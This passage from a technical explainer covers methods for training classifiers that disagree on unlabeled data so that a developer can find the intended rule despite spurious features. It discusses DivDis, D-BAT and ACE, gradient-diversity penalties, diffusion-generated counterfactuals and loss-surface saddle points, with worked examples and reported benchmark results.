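If the correct labels took the place of the critic, the disagreement would be the error of h. The error on T therefore equals the error on S plus Δ(h, y\*), where y\* is the correct labeling. Nobody can compute Δ(h, y\*) without target labels. But if the critic achieves at least as large a discrepancy as the correct labeling does, then

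error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + Δ(h, c)

The practical version adds an allowance for sampling error, which can be large. With 68 target examples, as in some of their tests, the allowance is about 18 percentage points at 99% confidence, even with unlimited training data.

The background classifier illustrates the advantage over an ensemble. A critic that classifies by shape gives the same labels as the background classifier on the two training combinations and different labels on the other two. If the target data contain all four combinations equally often, the discrepancy and the bound are both 50%, which is the classifier's true error. An ensemble of background classifiers would be unanimous, so it would have put the error at zero.

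Rosenfeld and Garg tested their method on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. Their critics were linear classifiers that used the original network's final class scores as inputs. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, which are explained below, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of cases. Estimates from four earlier methods that estimate the error directly were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. But the bound was less precise, missing the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods.

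The bound assumes that some critic's disagreement with the network can increase as much from training inputs to target inputs as the correct labeling's does. Rosenfeld and Garg justify this by arguing that correct labelings are usually fairly simple functions of the features a network has already learned. They expect the assumption to fail under domain-adversarial training, which removes features that distinguish the two sets of inputs. This makes it harder for a critic to agree with the network on training inputs and disagree on target inputs. For networks trained this way, the bound held in only 75% of cases.

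Simplicity bias could cause a similar failure. A critic that takes its inputs from a trained network can use only the information the network has kept. If a network trained on MNIST-CIFAR kept the digit and discarded the photograph, a critic built on that network could not rely on the photograph. *Agree to Disagree* makes the same objection to an earlier diversity method that builds all its models on one fixed, pretrained network.

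Even a successful critic does not show which rule ordinary training produced. If the original classifier had learned to use shape, a critic could learn to use the background, and the bound would again be 50% even though the classifier's true error was zero.

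## How do DivDis and D-BAT train models that disagree?

Rosenfeld and Garg trained their critic only to estimate how wrong an existing classifier might be. DivDis and D-BAT search for disagreement in a similar way, but they do it to produce models that a developer can inspect, so that the developer can deploy whichever has learned the intended rule. Two groups developed the methods independently, released them in early 2022, and presented them at ICLR in 2023. Both methods need labeled training data and unlabeled target data. DivDis trains all its models at once, while D-BAT trains one model at a time and pushes each new one to contradict the earlier ones.

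### The three loss terms of DivDis

DivDis uses a single network with several heads that share every layer except the last. Extra heads therefore cost very little. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, going from two heads to four raised the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496. Each training step takes one batch of labeled training examples and one batch of unlabeled target inputs, and adjusts the network to reduce the sum

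Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

Here fᵢ is head i, ŷᵢ is its prediction, and the developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The first term is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is low when a head assigns high probability to the correct training labels. Minimizing it trains every head to fit the training data.

The second term is the disagreement loss. It measures the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data:

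MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

The distribution p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) gives the frequency of each pair of answers, and p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) gives the frequencies that independent heads would produce. The program estimates p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for every pair of classes on each target input, then averaging the products over the batch. Mutual information is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's.

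Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between the heads' predictions. They rejected a loss that simply rewards different answers, though it would be easier to compute, because a function and its exact opposite differ on every input while relying on the same feature. Each function's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is as high as that of two identical heads.

The third term compares the share of target inputs that a head assigns to each class with the share the developer expects, p(y). Without it, a head could fit the training data and give every unfamiliar input the same label. A developer who expects similar class proportions in both datasets can set p(y) from the training labels. On Waterbirds-CC, removing this term lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5%, a moderate change given the variation between runs. The method also works with a poor guess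 for p(y), since worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds was still close to 80% when one class's expected share was set to 0.1.

A training step takes about twice as long as in ordinary training because the network processes two batches. Lee and colleagues found that the values of λ₁ and λ₂ that gave the highest accuracy on held-out training data were close to those that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the target data, so a developer can choose them without target labels.

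A small artificial task, in which the inputs are points in a square, shows how the heads separate. Training points labeled 0 come from the upper left quarter and those labeled 1 from the lower right, so a vertical boundary and a horizontal boundary both fit the training data. Target points come from all four quarters. For roughly the first 100 steps, the two heads reduced their cross-entropy and learned almost the same function that ordinary training produces. Mutual information then began to fall, and one head moved to the vertical boundary and the other to the horizontal one.

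Neither of these final heads matched the boundary from ordinary training, which was closer to diagonal. When the researchers trained 20 linear heads, the boundaries covered the whole range that fits the data, including the diagonal. So a short DivDis list can omit the function that ordinary training learns, even on a task with only two input features.

### Mutual information for circles and squares

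In the circles and squares example, suppose the target data contain all four combinations of shape and background equally often, and one head follows the shape rule while the other follows the background rule, both with certainty. Each head outputs 1 on half the inputs. Both output 1 on the circles with dark backgrounds, which make up a quarter of the inputs, the same fraction as if the heads were independent. The other three pairs of answers also occur a quarter of the time each, so the mutual information is 0.

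The AND rule outputs 1 on a quarter of the inputs and the OR rule on three quarters. If they were independent, both would output 1 on 3/16 of the inputs, but they do so on 4/16. Summing over all pairs of answers gives

½ ln(4/3) + ½ ln(8/9) ≈ 0.085 nats

where a nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The shape rule has a mutual information of 0.216 with either combined rule, and 0.693 with itself or with its opposite.

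The term for label proportions separates these pairs further. If the developer expects equal numbers of each class, this term is zero for shape and background and 0.131 each for AND and OR. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 10, the values Lee and colleagues used for MNIST-CIFAR, the total penalty is about 3.5 for the AND and OR pair, if the pair counts once, and zero for the shape and background pair. All four rules fit the training data equally well, but DivDis with two heads strongly favors the pair in which each rule uses one feature. This helps a developer who wants the shape rule, but it results from DivDis's penalties and is not evidence about what ordinary training would choose.

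Heads can also lower the mutual information by becoming less certain. Two identical heads that predict the training combinations with certainty and give each class 50% on the other combinations have a mutual information of 0.131, which is lower than that between the shape rule and the AND rule. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) criticize DivDis for this, arguing that without pressure toward confident predictions, heads may learn blends of two concepts. They report that DivDis was relatively poor at recovering both concepts on realistic datasets.

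### Deriving D-BAT from discrepancy

D-BAT starts from a bound on a model's error. Let h₁ be a model from ordinary training, and let F₀ be the set of all models that fit the training data as well as possible. *Agree to Disagree* assumes that at least one model in F₀, called h\*, also labels the target data correctly. The error of h₁ on the target data is then the rate at which it disagrees with h\*. Nobody can identify h\* without target labels, but it belongs to F₀, so

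disagreement(h₁, h\*) ≤ max over h₂ in F₀ of disagreement(h₁, h₂)

with both sides measured on the target data. If h₁ is the background rule and the target data are balanced, the maximum is 50%, the same bound that Rosenfeld and Garg's critic gives.

Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from one distribution to another, already used a measure of this kind called discrepancy. It takes the maximum over all models in the class. Limiting the maximum to models that fit the training data gives a tighter bound when the two tasks are closely related.

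The h₂ that reaches the maximum is also a useful addition to h₁, since it fits the same data and differs from h₁ as much as possible elsewhere. To find it by gradient descent, the paper makes two changes. It minimizes a measure of agreement instead of maximizing disagreement, and it replaces the strict requirement that h₂ belong to F₀ with the usual training loss. The second model then minimizes

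CE(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂)

where A is the agreement penalty, added up over the target data, and α is its weight. For two classes, the penalty on one target input is

−ln( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives class 0, and the other terms are defined similarly. The quantity in brackets is the probability that two labels drawn independently, one from each model's output, differ. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, this quantity is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.715. If h₁ stays at 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.693 when h₂ gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, and to 0.198 when h₂ gives it 0.1. An uncertain h₂ therefore reduces the penalty, but one that confidently disagrees with h₁ reduces it further.

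The table compares the two losses on balanced target data. The D-BAT values are averages over the four combinations. They assume 90% confidence because the penalty would be infinite if two models agreed with complete certainty.

| Pair of functions | Mutual information (nats) | Average agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0 | 0.957 |
| AND and OR | 0.085 | 0.957 |
| Shape and AND | 0.216 | 1.336 |
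| Shape and itself | 0.693 | 1.715 |
| Shape and its opposite | 0.693 | 0.198 |

The opposite of the shape rule has the lowest agreement penalty, but it gets every training label wrong, so the cross-entropy term rules it out. D-BAT's objective also doesn't favor either of the first two pairs, and the pair it finds depends on h₁. If ordinary training produces the background rule, the best second model is the shape rule, and if it produces the AND rule, the best second model is the OR rule.

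### Training order and the weight α

D-BAT finishes training h₁ before it begins h₂. *Agree to Disagree* also reports an attempt to train both models together, which was unstable and tended to produce more complex models. On an artificial task, joint training failed to recover the simplest solution, which ordinary training finds. The paper advises against losing that solution, since a developer does not know in advance which features are spurious. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) nevertheless describes D-BAT as training its models in parallel, so results reported for D-BAT may come from either procedure.

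The order of training also matters for forecasting, because the first model in a sequential D-BAT list comes from an ordinary training run. The list therefore always includes one sample of what ordinary training learns, whereas a DivDis list might not. D-BAT trains its later models on a different objective, so they don't show how often ordinary training would produce models like them.

For longer lists, each new model's penalty is the average of its penalties against all earlier models. With more than two classes, the program treats one model's predicted class as one outcome and all other classes as the second, then applies the same formula.

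The weight α determines how far h₂ may depart from the training labels to disagree with h₁. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, write the underlying goal as

α · (disagreement with h₁ on target data) − (error on training data)

A circle on a dark background makes up half the training data and a quarter of the balanced target data. If h₂ changes its answer there, it gains α/4 on the target data and loses 1/2 on the training data, so for any α below 2, the best h₂ keeps the training label. A circle on a light background never occurs in training, so h₂ can contradict h₁ there without losing anything on the training data.

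*Agree to Disagree* uses values of α from 1 down to 10⁻⁶ in its experiments and gives two reasons for the small values. Large networks can more easily learn to disagree on the target data without using a different feature for the training data. And when the target data resemble the training data, a strong penalty may force h₂ to misclassify inputs that h₁ classifies correctly.

### Theorem 3.1

*Agree to Disagree* proves that its objective produces models that use different features, under simplified conditions. There are two binary features, C and S, and a binary label Y. The theorem assumes the following:

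- In the training data C, S and Y always have the same value, and each value occurs half the time.
- The first model outputs C regardless of S.
- The target data contain only the combinations absent from training, C = 1 with S = 0 and C = 0 with S = 1, equally often.
- The second model can represent any function of C and S, matches the first on the training data, and minimizes the agreement penalty.

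The conclusion is that the second model outputs S regardless of C. The proof is short. Since the first model is certain of its answers, the average penalty on the target data reduces to

½ [ −ln p₂(0 | C=1, S=0) − ln p₂(1 | C=0, S=1) ]

This reaches its minimum of zero only if the second model outputs 0 with certainty in the first case and 1 with certainty in the second, which means it outputs S in both. It also outputs S on the training data, where the label equals S.

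If C is background and S is shape, the theorem describes a first model that classifies by background and a second that classifies by shape. This result depends on the first model having learned a single feature. If the first model has learned the AND rule, then by the same argument the second learns the OR rule, and neither isolates the shape.

The result also depends on there being only two features. Suppose the border of each figure also matches the label, thick for 1 and thin for 0, and the target data contain all six combinations absent from training. If the first model uses the background, the second minimizes the penalty by reversing the background rule on all six. It would output 0 for a circle on a dark background with a thin border, where the shape rule outputs 1. The second model would use neither shape nor border alone. A real network may still learn one of them, because simplicity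 bias also affects the second model, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

Daniels and colleagues provide some evidence that the first model matters in practice. When they ran D-BAT on the original Waterbirds, it reached 60.2% average accuracy on birds. When they gave the first model background labels and the second model bird labels, bird accuracy rose to 89.6%. They attribute the gain to the second model having a cleaner background classifier to disagree with. The 60.2% figure conflicts with the 88.7% that *Agree to Disagree* reports for D-BAT on Waterbirds. One likely reason is that the original researchers tuned α for this dataset, whereas Daniels and colleagues kept the settings from their experiments with complete correlation.

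The theorem's target data are also the source of a dispute over the two methods. When the data contain only the two mixed combinations, shape and background always give opposite answers, so their mutual information is 0.693, the highest possible value. *Agree to Disagree* calls mutual information theoretically the wrong measure for this reason. In its test on the task with points in a square, minimizing mutual information paired a horizontal boundary with a diagonal one, while maximizing disagreement paired it with the vertical one. But that test sampled target points only from the two quarters without training data. Lee and colleagues used all four quarters, where the vertical and horizontal boundaries have zero mutual information.

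*Agree to Disagree* also objects that estimating mutual information requires many predictions at once, while an agreement penalty applies to one input at a time and works with small batches.

### Results for D-BAT

*Agree to Disagree* tested D-BAT on three datasets with complete correlation. In the first, colored MNIST, every digit has its own color in training, so all the 1s are pink and all the 5s are orange. The test images have random colors. The second dataset pairs MNIST digits with pictures of coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, and the third is MNIST-CIFAR. The paper also used Waterbirds, Camelyon17, and Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of object in four visual styles.

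For most of these datasets, the researchers did one set of runs with unlabeled target data from the same distribution as the test data, and another with target data from a different distribution. The table gives test accuracy for a single model.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, same distribution | D-BAT, same distribution | Ordinary training, different distribution | D-BAT, different distribution |
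|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Ordinary training did little better than chance (10% for colored MNIST and 50% for the other two) on all three datasets with complete correlation. For the runs with a different target distribution, the researchers removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test sets of colored MNIST and used them, in random colors, as target data. That left five classes, so chance rose to 20%, which explains much of the higher score for ordinary training. D-BAT scored about 90% with either target distribution. Its second model could learn to use shape by disagreeing with the first about digits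 for which it had no labels.

This worked less well on MNIST-CIFAR. When the target data used photographs of frogs, cats and other subjects instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, not far above chance.

These scores are for whichever of the two D-BAT models did better on a labeled validation set. In the artificial datasets, the proxy is random in the validation set as well, so choosing the model requires labels from outside the training distribution. The scores measure whether the list contains a good model, but not whether a developer without those labels could find it.

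An average accuracy of 73.3% on MNIST-CIFAR shows that the model uses the photograph to some extent, but not whether it also uses the digit. A model that follows an AND rule, predicting "truck" only when a truck is paired with the digit one, would score 75% on the balanced test data because it would misclassify only trucks paired with zeros. A model that uses only the photograph but recognizes it poorly could score the same.

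Among the natural datasets, D-BAT made the biggest difference on Camelyon17, where the task is to recognize tumors. Accuracy still rose by 8.5 percentage points when the unlabeled images came from a hospital other than the test hospital. But the best penalty weight α for this dataset was 10⁻⁶. It is hard to see how such a small penalty changes accuracy so much, so this result is weaker evidence than the colored MNIST result that the second model found a different rule. On Office-Home, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between runs.

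D-BAT was also meant to improve uncertainty estimates. The researchers trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as target data, and tested the networks on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their top class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles usually gave theirs a probability below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were 0.8 points less accurate on the familiar classes.

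### Results for DivDis

Lee and colleagues trained two heads in most experiments and used up to 16 target labels to choose between them. On completely correlated MNIST-CIFAR, the chosen head scored over 75% on the target data. The AND rule would score about that much too, but the researchers also applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to a handful of training images. It showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

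Worst-group accuracy is a stricter test, because a combined rule would fail completely on one group. DivDis did well by this measure on Waterbirds-CC. The researchers made four similar tasks from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with labeled attributes, by keeping only training images in which two attributes match. They also used MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and made words such as "never" and "nothing" predict contradiction perfectly.

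| Intended feature | Proxy | Ordinary training, worst group | DivDis, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Contradiction (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did worse than ordinary training on one task, classifying wavy hair. High cheekbones, the proxy attribute in that task, predicted every training label, but ordinary training scored 71.9% on the worst group, so it can't have relied mainly on cheekbones. Perfect correlation with the labels did not by itself determine which feature the network learned. DivDis gave large improvements on tasks where ordinary training relied more heavily on the proxy.

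The benefit was less consistent when the training data contained counterexamples. On the original CelebA task, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. A method that gives extra weight to training examples a first model misclassifies reached 81.1%, but its accuracy fell to 40.6% when the researchers tuned it using only average accuracy.

Two of the tests used medical data with natural variation. In one, some chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain used to treat it, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Lee and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a healthy one. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737.

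On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabeled images. D-BAT's most comparable result is probably 88.8%, since in both cases the unlabeled images came from the benchmark's validation set. The difference between DivDis and D-BAT is within the variation between runs.

A final experiment tested whether DivDis could find more than two rules. Each input combined four small pictures from different datasets, and in training all four predicted the label. With two heads, the best accuracies for the four features were 98.1%, 66.5%, 62.5% and 51.5%. Four heads raised these to 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. The last feature was the CIFAR photograph, for which the accuracy ceiling on these tiny images was 68.7%. Even with one head for each feature, no head learned to use the photograph much.

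### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The two original losses apply to the whole of the target data. D-BAT penalizes agreement on every target input, including those on which all sensible rules agree, and DivDis pushes the predictions toward independence over the entire set. Each works best when the rules' answers on the target data are related in a particular way. Daniels and colleagues designed a method called ACE that asks for disagreement on only part of the data. With two heads, each training step works as follows:

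1. The developer sets a minimum share of target inputs on which the two rules should differ.
2. For every target input in the batch, the program computes the probability that the first head outputs 0 and the second 1, and the probability of the reverse.
3. It selects the inputs with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement, up to the minimum share.
4. It trains the heads to give those conflicting answers with confidence, and leaves the other target inputs out of the disagreement loss.

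The minimum share starts at zero and grows during training. Small accidental differences between the heads therefore determine which inputs the method selects first, and training then amplifies those differences. If the heads had begun to separate by shape and background, then with balanced circles and squares and a minimum share of 50%, the method would end up selecting all the mixed combinations.

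On the original Waterbirds, ACE with a minimum share of 50% had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. ACE's other head identified the background correctly in 90.7% of test images, while DivDis's did so in 72.9%. For someone who wants a list of hypotheses, background accuracy matters as much as worst-group accuracy, because a head that only partly follows the background describes the background rule poorly. The researchers used test labels to match heads with rules, so a developer would need some way to tell which head was which to get these results.

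Training for disagreement aims to maximize the number of different answers, but gradient descent can't work with counts, so every method substitutes a smooth loss. Marchant and colleagues proved that, for two losses used in related work, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, perfectly optimizing the substitute can fail to maximize the number of different answers, even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. They noted that D-BAT's loss has no guarantee against this either. Their replacement loss has the guarantee and produced more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Those tests concerned error bounds and the detection of harmful shifts, so they do not show whether D-BAT would find better alternatives with the new loss.

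Two methods from 2026 apply the idea to networks that have already been trained. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) froze a network that classifies satellite images and added five small heads. The heads were trained to predict the correct labels on clear images and to disagree on blurred copies of other training images, which replaced separate target data. Three such networks were at least as good as five complete ones at detecting images from two unfamiliar collections, with about 38% fewer parameters. The method is meant to flag unfamiliar images, so its heads need not correspond to rules a person could name.

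In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) search for members of the Rashomon set near a trained network. They insert small adjustable layers into it and use an evolutionary algorithm to find settings that preserve the network's accuracy but change its predictions, without retraining or computing gradients. They found multiple such variants on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 photographs.

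## Can alternatives be found without extra unlabeled data?

DivDis and D-BAT can separate two rules only if the unlabeled target data contain inputs on which those rules differ. Lee and colleagues call the use of such data a mild assumption, but a developer may have nothing beyond the training set. Some researchers have tried to do without such data by training models to depend on different parts of the input. Others have searched a network's parameter space for separate places where the training loss is low.

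### Finding another explanation

A network's input gradient measures how much its output would change if each input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, changed slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty on chosen parts of this gradient to the training loss:

Σₙ CE(n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

Here CE(n) is the cross-entropy on training example n, xₙᵢ is input value i of that example, and pₙₖ is the probability the network gives class k. Aₙᵢ is 1 for input values that the network should not rely on and 0 for the others. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ.

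An expert who knows which inputs are misleading can fill in A by hand. When nobody knows, a procedure called "find another explanation" fills it in automatically:

1. Train a network with every Aₙᵢ set to 0, which is ordinary training.
2. For each training example, mark the input values whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. With c = 0.67, this usually marked 2% to 5% of the values.
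3. Train a new network with the penalty on the marked values.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

As with sequential D-BAT, the first model on the list is a sample of what ordinary training learns.

Ross and colleagues tried this on five-by-five-pixel color images that either of two rules could classify. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same color and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training consistently learned the corner rule across random starts. The second network learned the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing because no other rule fit the data. They suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn because three pixels can take different colors in 24 ways, while four corners can match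 in only four.

In a separate test, they marked the corners by hand and varied the penalty's strength. The network learned a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of strengths. A developer who sets the penalty too low may therefore get a mixture instead of a second hypothesis.

The procedure also worked on Decoy MNIST, which adds a gray square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without the squares. The second network matched that baseline without information about which pixels were misleading. In later rounds, though, some networks used the squares again.

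A third dataset joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, so that either set could predict the label. The first network relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later networks relied on them less. They were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on test data without the flower measurements.

Ross and colleagues note that input gradients can be close to zero when an example is far from the decision boundary. A small gradient at a training example therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores that input. A network's output could barely change around each training picture and still depend on the background for pictures that lie between them.

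### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many models at once and penalize each pair for having similar input gradients. The models are small classifiers gᵢ that can share a feature extractor, a network that turns each training image n into a list of features hₙ. Training minimizes

Σᵢ CE(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₙ ∇gᵢ(hₙ) · ∇gⱼ(hₙ)

where ∇gᵢ is the gradient of the classifier's highest class score with respect to the features. The dot product is large when two gradients point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular.

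The penalty uses only training examples, but it affects predictions elsewhere. Near a training example, a classifier's score is approximately

g(h) ≈ g(hₙ) + (h − hₙ) · ∇g(hₙ)

All the models must fit the training label, so their values of g(hₙ) are similar. If their gradients differ, their predictions separate as h moves away from hₙ.

In the circles and squares example, let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let b be +1 for a dark background and −1 for a light one. Each of the four rules can then be written as a score that is positive when the rule outputs 1: s for shape, b for background, s + b − 1 for AND, and s + b + 1 for OR.

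| Pair of rules | Dot product of gradients | Mixed combinations on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Shape and AND | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Shape and itself | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| AND and OR | 2 | 2 of 2 |

The AND and OR rules disagree on both combinations missing from training, yet their gradients are identical. The penalty therefore favors models that use different inputs and can miss rules that combine the same inputs differently. It can also reward a change that doesn't affect behavior. For example, the score 2b − s fits the training data and its dot product with the shape score is −1, but it gives the same answers as the background rule on all four combinations. A neural network can compute these rules with curved scores that have other gradients, so the values in the table are only a guide.

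### The collages experiment

Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on four-picture collages like those in the DivDis experiment. Each collage combines a handwritten digit, a house number from the SVHN dataset, an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, all four pictures predict the label. Each of the four test sets leaves one picture predictive and randomizes the other three.

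The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set. The ceiling is the accuracy of a network trained on data where only that picture predicts the label.

| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
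| 8 diverse models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| 32 diverse models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| 96 diverse models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |

The researchers repeated the experiment five times, and all 160 ordinary networks relied on the digit alone. At 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of such runs would learn anything else. With the gradient penalty, every collection of 32 models included some that used each of the four pictures, and a typical model did well on only one test set. The four DivDis heads, which had target data, averaged 73.5%, about the same as eight models trained with the penalty.

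The diverse collection has far better coverage, but the 160 ordinary runs are still the better basis for a forecast.

Collages also suit this method unusually well. The classifiers worked directly on pixels, and the four features occupy separate pixels, unlike an object's shape and color, which occupy the same ones.

The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. In one dataset, the training photographs show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them in other places. The best of 64 models built on a fixed, pretrained network scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Two existing penalties that treat each model separately reached 67.0%, so most of this gain didn't require diversity. On PACS, where models train on three visual styles and are tested on the fourth, the best of 64 models averaged 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for models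 that differed only in their random seeds. Picking the best model for these figures required test labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried the gradient penalty on Waterbirds-CC, using their own implementation, and reported a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. That is close to the 34.8% from averaging two ordinary networks and far below the 82.4% from DivDis, which had the advantage of unlabeled target data. The low score is weak evidence against the gradient penalty because it could result from choices made in this one reimplementation. Teney and colleagues found that results depend on the number of models and the strength of the penalty, and that the choice of layer determines what the penalty compares. In a standard image network, comparing gradients after the features have been averaged over the whole picture discards the differences between locations.

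### Generating the inputs on which models disagree

Another option is to keep a disagreement loss but generate the target data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new images from pure noise. They train it on the same completely correlated data as the classifiers. If training stops at the right time, some of its images combine features that never occurred together in that data. For circles and squares, it would have to produce a circle on a light background after being trained on circles only on dark backgrounds.

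The timing matters because the generator's output changes during training. Early on, it produces many new combinations, but the images don't look much like the data. Later, the images are realistic and some still contain new combinations. With further training, the generator reproduces the training combinations almost exactly. The researchers measured this on ColorDSprites, a dataset of simple colored shapes, using a classifier trained on every combination of features. A developer with only the correlated data could not train such a classifier.

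They then trained groups of 100 networks to fit the real labels and to disagree on 3,000 generated images, using five disagreement losses, one adapted from DivDis. In each dataset, all the networks trained without a disagreement loss relied on the same feature. The table gives the largest share of networks that any of the five losses moved away from that feature. The accuracies are averages on new data with the original correlation.

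| Dataset | Feature used by ordinary training | Moved away, real images | Moved away, generated images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | Color | 16% | 11% | 100% | 78.6% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 14% | 9% | 85.7% | 65.0% |

The real images in this comparison contained new combinations of features. Generated images worked less well than real ones, but they led some networks to use other features. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) compares ten networks trained this way and finds that several depended much less on the main feature, whereas ordinary networks were almost identical.

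The drop in accuracy is a more serious problem, because many of these networks evidently fit the training data too poorly to count as alternatives. Scimeca and colleagues also classified each network by the feature on which it scored highest, so a network could count as using shape even if it used shape badly. The loss adapted from DivDis preserved accuracy better, at 91.6% on ColorDSprites and 85.7% on CelebA, but it moved only 6% of the networks on ColorDSprites and none on CelebA.

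### Curvature and saddle points

The second family of methods searches the loss surface for alternatives. For a network with two parameters, each pair of values is a point on a map, and the training loss is the height of the ground there. The gradient gives the slope at that point, and ordinary training repeatedly takes small steps in the steepest downhill direction.

The Hessian is a table of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes from point to point. A small step along one of its eigenvectors changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The loss curves upward along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative ones. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as height does on a mountain pass.

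Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is

L(u, v) = ½ (1 − uv)²

When both weights are zero, the loss is ½ and the slope is zero. The second derivative is 0 for each weight alone and −1 for the two together, so the Hessian has two eigenvectors:

- (1, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The loss falls if both weights increase or both decrease.
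- (1, −1), with eigenvalue +1. The loss rises if one weight increases and the other decreases.

Suppose we move along the first direction to u = v = t. The curvature along it is then 3t² − 1, which stays negative until t is about 0.58, where the loss is 0.22. From there, ordinary descent leads to u = v = 1 and a loss of zero. The opposite branch leads to u = v = −1. Both endpoints have uv = 1, so they represent the same hypothesis with different parameters.

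A larger network of this kind can have branches that lead to different hypotheses. Let its output for circles and squares be u₁v₁s + 2u₂v₂b, where the factor 2 makes the background a stronger signal than the shape. When all four weights are zero, there are two downhill directions. One moves u₁ and v₁ together, has an eigenvalue of −1, and leads to the shape rule. The other moves u₂ and v₂ together, has an eigenvalue of −2, and leads to the background rule.

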